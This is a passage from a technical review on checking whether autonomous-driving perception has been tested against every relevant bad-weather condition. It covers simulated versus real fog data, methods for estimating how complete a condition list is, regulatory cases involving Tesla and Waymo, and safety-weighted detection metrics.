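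The simple rules may well suit Zhang and colleagues' question of whether a detector can fall back on its camera as the lidar gets worse. Their modification raised the score in all 25 combinations of weather and severity, by 1.0 to 7.0 points. These results do not show how the gains transfer to real weather, where precipitation, light and dirt on the sensors interact.

### Recorded bad weather and its limits

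The dataset that researchers most often use to check simulated weather is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, describe how they drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove each route again on a clear day. They used GPS to match every bad-weather image to a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint. Their comparison with earlier datasets counts the images with a class label for every pixel:

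| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sakaridis and colleagues consider the labels in BDD100K unreliable, because its annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as clear ones. ACDC's annotators first labelled only what they could recognise with certainty, then filled in the rest using the clear image and the surrounding video. This took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total. The clear image shows a kerb hidden by fog, but not a pedestrian, who wasn't there when the clear image was taken. For people, the annotators had only the video, so the labels are probably weakest for the objects that matter most to the robotaxi.

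The way ACDC was collected also limits what it can support. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded one condition at a time, so the dataset has no fog at night and can't test most of the pairs of conditions in the robotaxi's table. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense and picked images by hand for complexity and variety, so how often a scene appears in ACDC doesn't show how often it occurs on the road. The paired images of the same place also differ in more than weather, because the camera was in front of the windscreen on clear days and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

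ACDC has no lidar data. For lidar, Hahner and colleagues used Seeing Through Fog, which has test sets of 946 scenes in light fog and 786 in dense fog. The dense-fog set contains 490 pedestrians but only 28 cyclists. Mohamed and Huang point out that fewer people and vehicles are on the streets in dense fog, so recordings made then contain fewer objects per frame. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the DAWN dataset, which covers sand as well as fog, rain and snow, and notes that real bad-weather test sets are still fairly small.

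### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors with and without their simulated fog and tested them in real dense fog. Training with simulated fog improved car detection for all five, raising the AP of PointPillars from 35.2 to 39.1, for example. It improved pedestrian detection for three and worsened it for two. Because these results measure the effect of training on simulated fog, they don't show whether a detector's score in simulated fog predicts its score in real fog.

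To test whether results on simulated corruptions predict results in real conditions, researchers score many models on both and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used their overlapping score to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and colour distortions. They built thousands of random benchmarks from these categories and correlated the accuracy 21 image classifiers lost on each benchmark with the accuracy they lost on five sets of unaltered images. The average correlation for benchmarks with six corruptions was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six.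 It rose to 0.75 for benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six categories, while the correlation for the older ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P was no higher than about 0.70.

The one exception was ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the original test set, where both older benchmarks predicted the results better. The five sets contain sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions, among other things, but none is about weather. The experiment is a good reason to include varied corruptions, but the robotaxi's developers can't use it to check whether their simulated fog is realistic.

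Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the comparison for driving. They took segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes and scored them on ACDC and on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
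| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A completeness argument depends on the individual rows, so it can't rely on Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the first row, that nobody needs to collect real images to compare models. A correlation of 0.35 means that scores in simulated fog account for only 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. A frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted the real fog results better than the fog filter did. The simulated snow had the highest correlation, even though it looks nothing like real snow to a person. The last row is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter and wasn't meant to imitate night.

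Even the high correlations need careful interpretation because they are calculated from raw scores, and a generally better network will tend to do better on both datasets. The robotaxi's developers should therefore also calculate how well scores on clean images correlate with the real results. If that correlation is just as high, the simulated corruption has added nothing to the prediction.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings can reverse between simulated and real conditions. It tested 23 models that answer questions about videos, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. One model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, beat the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, but lost to it in all four real conditions. The real clips had different scenes and different questions, which could explain some of the reversal, and these models aren't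 object detectors. Training on the simulated videos still raised another model's accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, so simulated weather can evidently be good enough for training even when it ranks models in the wrong order.

The size of the drop in real weather is also hard to measure. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest drop, at night, was 62.9% of the clear-weather mAP. But the clear-weather score came from BDD100K, so the drop also includes the effect of changing country and camera. The fog images contain only 23 buses, too few to score that class reliably. Mahin and colleagues also list 1,661 rain images, although ACDC was published with 1,000, so it is unclear exactly which images they used.

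### A validation procedure for the robotaxi

The developers can avoid most of these problems by making their own paired recordings. They park the car on a closed street on a clear day and place a dummy in a dark coat at measured distances between 10 and 40 m. On a foggy day they repeat the placements with a visibility meter beside the car. Then they add simulated fog of the measured visibility to the clear recordings. The street, the sensors and the dummy are the same in the real and simulated fog recordings, and the labels are exact even where nobody can see the dummy.

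The developers first compare simulated and real sensor data on statistics such as the number and intensity of lidar points on the coat, the number and position of false points, and the contrast of the coat in the image. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, requires its simulated rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real images on selected statistics. It also states that this doesn't test whether model rankings carry over to real weather. A mismatch shows that the simulation needs work, but the detector may still respond differently to simulated and real data that match on a few statistics. If the developers adjust the simulation to fit some foggy days, they should check it on others.

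The next comparison is between the detector's errors, placement by placement. Suppose the developers have 200 placements:

| | Found in real fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in simulated fog** | 130 | 30 |
| **Missed in simulated fog** | 30 | 10 |

The detector misses 20% of the dummies in both simulated and real fog, so the totals match. But the simulation predicted only 10 of the 40 real misses, and 8 would be expected by chance. The 30 dummies in the top right cell are the cases that the counter-hypothesis about test data describes.

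Real fog changes from minute to minute, so the developers should record each placement twice in real fog. If the two real recordings differ as often as the real and simulated ones do, the differences between real and simulated recordings are not evidence against the simulation. The developers should also record on several foggy days, because a thousand frames from one morning amount to little more than one test.

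Finally, the developers record the range of conditions in which the simulation matched reality. For example, this might be uniform fog in daylight, with visibility of 50 to 300 m and pedestrians up to 40 m away, for a specific camera, lidar and software version. Steam is outside this range. So is fog at night, even if the developers have validated fog and darkness separately, because the car's headlights light up the fog in front of it. If they retrain the detector, they can keep the comparison of sensor data but have to repeat the comparison of errors.

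### When the ranking transfers but the drop does not

Suppose the developers test three candidate detectors in both kinds of fog and the pass criterion allows 5% of pedestrians to be missed:

| | Missed in simulated fog | Missed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Detector E | 2% | 8% |
| Detector F | 4% | 13% |
| Detector G | 6% | 18% |

The correlation is 1, so the ranking is the same in simulated and real fog. But E and F pass in simulated fog, while all three fail in real fog. The developers can use this simulation to choose E, to check whether a software update has made fog performance worse, and to find the combinations most worth testing on a track. They can't use it to decide whether E is safe enough, and they shouldn't use the simulated miss rates to calculate residual risk.

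A formula for correcting simulated miss rates works only if the new detector resembles the ones used to derive it. For the three detectors in the table, the real rate is always 2.5 times the simulated rate plus 3 percentage points, so a similar detector that misses 1% in simulation should miss 5.5% in reality. But if its developers trained the new detector on the simulated fog, it may have learned to handle that particular fog and still miss 15% in real fog.

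The pass criterion for dense fog therefore has to be tested in real fog, from recordings or a chamber. Until the developers have tested E in enough real fog, their coverage table should mark dense fog as covered for comparing detectors but not yet covered for the safety claim. If the detectors' ranking had also reversed, they couldn't count the simulated tests for either purpose.

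## Searching for conditions the list leaves out

The robotaxi's developers could derive their list carefully, test every pair of conditions on it, validate their simulated fog, and still have left out steam. Recordings from the road may contain conditions missing from the list, but the developers can't watch every recording, so they need a way to pick the ones worth watching.

### Flagging errors that known conditions don't explain

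*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian network to pick out triggering conditions. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to the things they influence. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values.

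*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes a seven-node network for lidar. Two experts drew the arrows between the nodes. A missed object can result from occlusion (something hides part of it), truncation (part of it lies outside the sensor's view) or reflection. Weather affects the road surface and the light, which both affect reflection. The probabilities come from counting cases in training data.

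Suppose the robotaxi's developers start with a single cause, whether something partly hides the pedestrian, and have 999 pedestrians in their training data:

| | Found | Missed | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 735 | 15 | 2% |
| Partly hidden | 166 | 83 | 33% |

For every pedestrian in a separate test set, they look up how probable the actual outcome was and compare it with the training cases. If M is the number of training cases, L the number with a less probable outcome and E the number with an equally probable one, the p-value is a range:

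L ÷ (M + 1) to (L + E + 1) ÷ (M + 1)

For a miss in plain view, L is 0 and E is 15, so the range is 0 to 1.6%. For a miss of a partly hidden pedestrian, L is 15 and E is 83, so the range is 1.5% to 9.9%. Adee and colleagues set the threshold at 5%. The first range is entirely below the threshold, so that miss counts as 1. About 42% of the second range is below it, so that miss counts as 0.42. Pedestrians the detector found count as 0 in this example.

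The test flags a scene if its total is more than 5% of the number of objects in it. In a scene with ten pedestrians, the limit is 0.5, so missing one pedestrian in plain view is enough to flag the scene, but missing one who is partly hidden is not.

Experts then look at the flagged scenes. If they see nothing unusual, they attribute the errors to chance. If they see steam, the developers label steam throughout the data, add a node for it with an arrow to "missed", recalculate the tables and repeat the test. A miss in steam should no longer be improbable, so the test should flag fewer scenes. If it flags more, the experts have probably named the wrong cause.

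### What the lidar trial found

Adee and colleagues tried this on recordings made mostly on European motorways by a car with four lidars on its roof. They say the dataset has about 20,000 instances, but their counts by road type add up to about 200,500. They randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and held out the other 20%, and the test flagged an average of 3.68% of the held-out scenes. The percentage varied with the split, so they gave the experts the splits with the most flagged scenes.

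| Node tested | Flagged scenes | Experts found no new condition | Experts named a new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 62 | 29 | 33 |
| Occlusion | 121 | 56 | 65 |
| Reflection | 23 | 10 | 13 |

The experts named ten different explanations for missed objects, often several for one scene. They mentioned traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They also mentioned labelling errors eight times, which are useful to find but aren't triggering conditions.

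They could retest only explanations for which they had labels:

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density added as a cause of misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density added as a cause of occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density added as a cause of reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road added as a cause of misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
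| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) added as a cause of misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

It isn't very surprising that dense traffic leads to more hidden and missed vehicles. Cars on a trailer are a better example of something people leave off a list, but the data had no labels for them, so that explanation remained untested. The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 data points, about 0.4%, came from urban roads. Adee and colleagues also accept that traffic density might be a proxy for an unidentified third variable, and that the network may still be incomplete after many rounds.

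The test is designed to find rare errors. If steam drifted over every crossing in the city, misses in plain view would be common in the training data too, and the test would not flag them. Adee and colleagues assume that rare scenes occur only in the test data, but admit that training and test sets are usually highly correlated. The robotaxi's developers could reduce this correlation by training on summer recordings and testing on winter ones.

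A test can flag a missed pedestrian only if the labels show that she was there. If steam hides her from both the lidar and the people who label the recording, the data will show no error.

### When new conditions stop appearing

Developers can also plot the number of distinct conditions they have found against the amount of driving they have reviewed. If the resulting saturation curve flattens, more driving of the same kind will add little. Suppose the robotaxi's developers review 2,500 encounters with pedestrians every month and assign each encounter to one type of condition:

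| Month | Encounters so far | Types found so far | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 2,500 | 27 | 27 |
| July | 5,000 | 34 | 7 |
| August | 7,500 | 38 | 4 |
| September | 10,000 | 41 | 3 |
| October | 12,500 | 52 | 11 |

By September, the number of conditions found has levelled off and the list looks nearly finished, because the developers have seen most of what their city offers in summer. When the mornings turn cold in October, the cars encounter conditions missing from the list, including fog, wet leaves on their sensor covers and steam over the vents.

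The same happens with places. A curve drawn from the motorway recordings of Adee and colleagues could be perfectly flat and still provide almost no information about city streets.

Shuffling the recordings before plotting them makes the curve smoother, but it scatters the 11 new types from October along the whole curve and hides the jump that would have warned the developers. The developers should keep the recordings in order and draw a separate curve for each season and district. A district with few recordings will then have a visible short, steep curve, which a combined curve would hide.

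### The Good–Turing estimate

A flattening curve doesn't give the probability of meeting something new. The Good–Turing estimate does, using only the types seen exactly once:

probability that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen once ÷ number of observations

If the developers remove one encounter from the data, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type was seen once. If they do this for every encounter in turn, putting each one back before removing the next, the share whose type is missing from the rest equals the number of types seen once divided by the number of encounters.

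By the end of September, the developers have 10,000 encounters, which they treat as independent. If ten of the 41 types have appeared only once, an estimated 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% of future encounters will be of a new type. The developers should expect two or three new types in the next 2,500 encounters. They find 11 because conditions in October differ from those in the months they sampled.

The 0.1% is an estimate of how often all unseen types occur together, not of how many there are. Suppose the city has 100 rare conditions, each present in one encounter in 100,000. In 10,000 encounters, the developers would see about nine of them once and about 90 not at all. The unseen conditions would together account for roughly 0.09% of encounters, and the formula would also give 0.09%, based on the nine single sightings. The estimate would be accurate, but about nine-tenths of the rare conditions would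 still be missing from the list.

The estimate also varies by chance. Another 10,000 encounters on the same streets could easily include six types seen only once, or 15. If there were none, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't prove the list is complete.

Zhu's workshop results give a rough idea of how incomplete a new list can be. Of the 122 conditions, 107 appeared in only one of the ten scenes. The other 15 appeared in two to ten scenes each, so counting each condition once per scene gives between 137 and 257 observations. Dividing 107 by the number of observations gives an estimate of the share of conditions noted in an eleventh scene that would have been new, between 42% and 78%. People chose the scenes and thought up the conditions, so this isn't a proper sample, but the share would probably have been roughly half.

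For the robotaxi, the 0.1% figure is only as reliable as its assumptions, which matter because the residual risk calculation uses the figure again.

The encounters have to be separate events, drawn from the streets, seasons and hours in which the service will run. If 20 pedestrians walk through one plume of steam in an evening, steam counts as seen 20 times although the car came across it once. Counting video frames is worse because every condition lasts for more than one frame, so no type is ever seen exactly once and the estimate is always zero. The developers should count each plume once per place and day.

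**Fixed categories.** The estimate drops to 0.04%, without any more driving, if reviewers group six of the ten single sightings under "particles in the air", and it may rise if they divide rain by drop size. Before they start counting, they need a rule for what makes two conditions different, for example that they affect different stages of the sensing chain.

The estimate counts only events that someone notices, so steam plumes that reviewers file under "clear" don't change it, however common they are. A condition that goes unnoticed because it hides the pedestrian from everyone is likely to be dangerous. The developers could check for missed conditions by asking a second group to review a sample of the encounters marked "clear".

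### How long to record: the coupon collector

Before collecting any data, the developers may want to know how much they need. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem: someone buys packets that each contain one random coupon, and wants the whole series. If there are N equally likely types, the average number of packets is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 20 types this gives about 72 encounters. But conditions on the road are far from equally likely, and the rarest one determines how long the search takes. If one of the 20 appears in one encounter in 10,000, the developers will need 10,000 encounters on average just to see that one.

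It is therefore more useful to pick a minimum exposure, p, and ask how many encounters, T, would show every type at least that common with a probability of 95%. A single type with exposure p stays unseen with a probability of about e^(−pT). For N types, the probability that at least one stays unseen is no more than N times as large, so it is enough that

T = ln(N ÷ 0.05) ÷ p

With 20 types and a minimum exposure of one in 10,000, T is about 60,000 encounters. Lowering the minimum to one in 100,000 raises T to about 600,000. The number of types, N, is a guess, but it affects T much less. With 200 types and the original minimum, T is only about 83,000.

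The developers can use the calculation to plan how much to record, and an assessor can check their claim to have recorded enough to see every condition present in at least one encounter in 10,000. The calculation doesn't cover rarer conditions. Good–Turing estimates the combined exposure of all unseen conditions, but it can't guarantee that any particular condition would have turned up. The developers can use both methods, which rely on the same assumptions about sampling, categories and whether conditions are noticed.

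### Monitoring the cars in service

A fleet in service meets far more pedestrians than any test programme, so most of the rare conditions will first appear in service. The cars can't upload everything, so onboard software has to select what people will review. Disagreement between camera and lidar is an obvious trigger for selection, but it fails for conditions such as spray that degrade both sensors at once.

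Late detections are a better trigger because the car usually detects the pedestrian eventually. Once she is in the object list, software can trace her path backwards through the recording to find when she came into view. If she was in view from 40 m away but entered the list only at 15 m, something delayed the detection, even if the car never came near her. Hard braking, requests for remote help and complaints from passengers or pedestrians can also be triggers.

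Recordings selected in this way can't be used for Good–Turing estimates, because they over-represent difficult encounters. To estimate what the list still leaves out, the developers also need encounters picked at random. They still need the triggered recordings to find new conditions, because rare ones turn up slowly in a random sample. With 500 random encounters a week, a condition present in one encounter in 5,000 will appear about once every ten weeks.

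When a surprise turns up, the developers should decide which part of their argument it refutes:

| Finding | Example for the robotaxi | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| The condition was missing from the list | Steam hides a pedestrian | The derivation of the list: which prompt should have led to steam, and what else did that prompt miss? |
| It was on the list, but nobody tested it at this severity or in this combination | Light fog, light rain, a dirty cover and dusk together | The choice of severities and combinations |
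| The developers tested it and accepted the result | The detector passes in simulated fog but reports a pedestrian late in real fog | The realism of the test data and the pass criteria |

Adding a row for steam and retraining the detector would close only that one gap. The developers should also restrict the service until they understand the problem, for example by keeping the cars off streets with vents on cold days. It helps to decide in advance which events trigger a review and who can order a restriction, since both are harder to settle once cars are carrying passengers.

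### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. When Tesla began moving away from radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

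NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), on 18 March 2026 with nine crashes identified, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

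The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and is assessing whether the software detects poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, includes questions like those an assessor might ask about a completeness argument. The agency asks which visibility conditions the system can and cannot recognise, how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training, validation and test data.

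Tesla had to answer the questions about recognised conditions and test data by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight other questions to 23 September. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to mid-October 2026 and lists no outcome.

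Poor visibility was evidently on Tesla's list, since the company had built software to detect it. It isn't publicly known whether Tesla had tested glare and dust as severe as in these crashes, or had tested them and accepted the results. Either way, the letter calls the conditions "relatively common", so searching for rare, unlisted conditions would have been the wrong remedy.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If so, any estimate based on counts of these crashes would be too low.

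### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews had already pulled another from high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on 20 April and, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, began a recall four days later.

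The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. So standing water was on the list, and perception could detect it, which a perception benchmark would have counted as a success. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the problem was specific to higher-speed roads. This suggests that Waymo either hadn't tested deep water together with higher speeds or had judged slowing down to be enough, though the public record doesn't show which.

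The restriction came quickly, but the final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The weather limits and new maps were an interim measure.

Another Waymo recall shows why monitoring must continue after a repair. The company updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights, and reported that the whole affected fleet had the update by 17 November 2025. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Stopped school buses would normally be on a list of conditions for the United States, and Waymo had already accepted a fix for them.

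## Connecting detection scores to dangerous driving

Waymo's software could detect a flooded lane and still let the car drive into it, so good detection doesn't guarantee safe driving. Many of the objects a detector misses don't affect what the car should do, so poor detection isn't always dangerous either. The robotaxi's developers need a pass criterion that, unlike average accuracy, separates harmless errors from dangerous ones.

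### Equal averages, unequal danger

Suppose a test contains 100 parked cars, each 60 m away in another lane, and 100 pedestrians, each crossing 20 m in front of the robotaxi as it drives at 50 km/h. Two invented detectors, H and J, find everything in clear air. In fog, each misses 20 objects:

| | Parked cars found | Pedestrians found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector H | 80 | 100 | 90% |
| Detector J | 100 | 80 | 90% |

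H's errors are harmless, since the robotaxi isn't heading for those cars and will probably detect them as it gets closer. J's errors lead to collisions because the robotaxi needs about 21 m to stop. An average can also stay the same while the danger grows. If a software update made H find ten more parked cars and ten fewer pedestrians, its score would still be 90%.

Standard benchmarks also ignore how dangerous a missed detection is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m straight ahead.

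### A pass criterion from the stopping distance

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

For the robotaxi, v is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), t is 0.5 s and a is 7 m/s² on a dry road. The service also runs in rain, where the developers might assume that a is 5 m/s².

They also have to allow for the time it takes to confirm a detection. Detectors often report nonexistent objects for a single frame, so suppose the robotaxi adds a pedestrian to its object list only after detecting her in three consecutive frames. At ten frames per second, the third frame comes 0.2 s after the first.

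| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled during the delay | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |
| Travelled while braking | 13.8 m | 19.3 m |
| Stopping distance | 20.7 m | 26.2 m |
| Travelled during confirmation | 2.8 m | 2.8 m |
| First detection needed by | 23.5 m | 29.0 m |

On a dry road, the detector must then find the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, starting at least 23.5 m away, and she must stay on the list until the car has stopped. These distances are measured from the front bumper. If the lidar sits 2 m behind it, the developers have to add 2 m to the distance required from the lidar.

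No detector can meet this criterion for someone who steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead. The developers can instead limit how long the detector takes to add that person to the list after they come into view. Whether the car should have passed the van more slowly is a question about the planner.

In their stop-sign study, Vassilev and colleagues also tied their confidence threshold of 0.75 to the stopping distance, and they require the detectors' average confidence to stay above that threshold as the car gets closer. Their distances correspond to a reaction time of about one second. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance on a dry road would then be 27 m, and every extra tenth of a second would add 1.4 m. They cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated cars in California, so assuming half a second is optimistic unless the robotaxi's developers have measured it.

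Their two runs with a real car and a partly hidden sign show why confidence has to stay high. At 10 mph (16 km/h), confidence passed 0.75 about 28 m from the sign, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A test that measured confidence only at the stopping distance would have passed this run, although an automated car might have released its brakes during the dip. At 25 mph (40 km/h), confidence was still near zero at the stopping distance of about 19 m and didn't reach 0.75 until about 13 m.

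A human drove in both runs, so they don't show how an automated car would have reacted. The average is also an odd thing to test, because no car drives on the mean confidence of five detectors. A car using the best of the five might have passed even though the average failed.

### Weighting errors by danger

A criterion like this one gives a yes or no for each encounter. Safety-weighted metrics also grade the errors, which helps developers decide what to fix first. Kaul and colleagues turn a missed object into the braking it would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, their equations reduce to

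required deceleration = v² ÷ 2(R − v × t)

Given its half-second delay, the robotaxi would have to brake at 2.9 m/s² for a pedestrian detected at 40 m and at 12 m/s² for one detected at 15 m, which is more than its tyres can deliver. The score for a miss is the highest braking rate required while the miss lasts. For a phantom, Kaul and colleagues estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom stayed about 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 s and scored 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

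On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. These figures depend on their assumptions that the car has a delay of 0.3 s and can brake at up to 10 m/s². Under those assumptions, stopping for the pedestrian at 15 m requires braking at 8.9 m/s², so a collision after the same late detection counts as avoidable.

Recorded data can also understate the danger of a miss. In another recording, a detector missed a vehicle ahead for about 16 s, yet the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because the recording car wasn't relying on this detector and slowed down in time. A car that relied on it might have kept going. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding and ranking failures, but not as a replacement for closed-loop tests, in which the software's output controls the car.

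An object can also be on the list but in the wrong place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score a detected object on whether its box covers the real object as seen from the car, and whether the box is no farther away than the object. If a truck is 20 m away, a box 1 m too near and a box 1 m too far have the same ordinary distance error. The distance part of the safety score is 1 for the near box and 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95 for the far one, because a planner that trusts the far box will brake too late. (The published formula has a maximum where its description requires a minimum.)

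They averaged this safety score with the nuScenes detection score and compared several measures with collision rates in closed-loop simulation:

| Measure | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.81 |
| nuScenes detection score averaged with the safety score | 0.93 |

Squaring these figures shows that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate and the combined score accounts for 86%, which is a good reason to choose between detectors by the combined score. The result doesn't establish how high the score must be for a car to be safe in fog, and it comes from a simulation by the group that designed the metric.

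Other metrics differ in which errors they count. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for detection time. *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lanes together because an error about the lane can change which objects matter. Both papers warn that a good score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

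### What tracking and planning do with an error

A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and can predict where the object is when the detector misses it in a frame. Suppose two detectors, K and L, each find a pedestrian in 20 of 30 frames. K misses her in every third frame, while L finds her in the first 20 and misses her in the last ten. Both have a recall of 67%.

Under the three-in-a-row rule, K never adds her to the list. L adds her after 0.2 s but then loses her for a second, during which the car can travel 14 m. If the developers change the rule to three detections in any five frames and let the tracker bridge gaps of up to half a second, K's misses become harmless but L's remain dangerous. The benchmark therefore has to run on sequences of frames, with the tracker the car will use. A tracker helps least when the conditions causing the misses persist, as with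 fog or a dirty lens.

The planner can compensate for a detection error, for instance by continuing to brake for a moment after a pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects. It can also make an error worse, as Xing and colleagues' road sweeper did when it tried to steer around misclassified pedestrians. Developers can measure this effect by running the planner on the detected objects and on the true ones, then comparing the two planned paths. The result depends on the planner, so they have to repeat the measurement when they update the planner.

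Improving detection where it matters most can also improve driving. Liao and colleagues trained the perception part of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from sensor data, to give more weight to the nearer parts of objects. The network's collision rate fell by almost 30%.

### Corrupted sensor data on a moving car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, directly tested whether offline results predict how a car drives. They collected 72 corruptions of camera and lidar data, applied them to recordings, then fed those that ran fast enough into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars and three curves, but no junctions or pedestrian crossings.

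They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that steers directly from the camera image. The other groups lidar points into objects without a neural network and passes those objects to a planner. They applied each corruption at its highest severity first and tried lower severities only if the car failed.

| Corruption | Offline result | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Mean squared steering error 0.10 | Hit a parked car at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
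| Camera: raindrops | Mean squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Lidar: impulse noise | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |
| Lidar: thinned point cloud | Kept 74% of detections | Completed the route at the highest severity |

The rank correlation between the camera system's steering error offline and its failure rate on the street was 0.56. For the lidar system, the correlation between the share of detections lost offline and the failure rate on the street was 0.40. A correlation of 1 would mean that the corruptions ranked in the same order offline and on the street. None of the camera system's five worst cases offline was among its five worst on the street, compared with two of the five for the lidar system.

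Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that brief gaps in detection explain many of the lidar failures. During the drives, parked cars vanished from the object list and reappeared a few frames later, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Their coverage measure can't confirm this because they report it only for successful runs, where it never fell below 94%.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The team made 119 runs on the street, roughly one for each corruption and severity, and the outcome of a single run can vary. On a real wet road, the original camera system completed one run out of three. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the failures under impulse noise, which occurred at every severity. The results also come from one car on one street, and neither system resembles the robotaxi's learned, fused detector. The results are still enough to reject the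 assumption that a corruption with a small offline effect is safe on the road.

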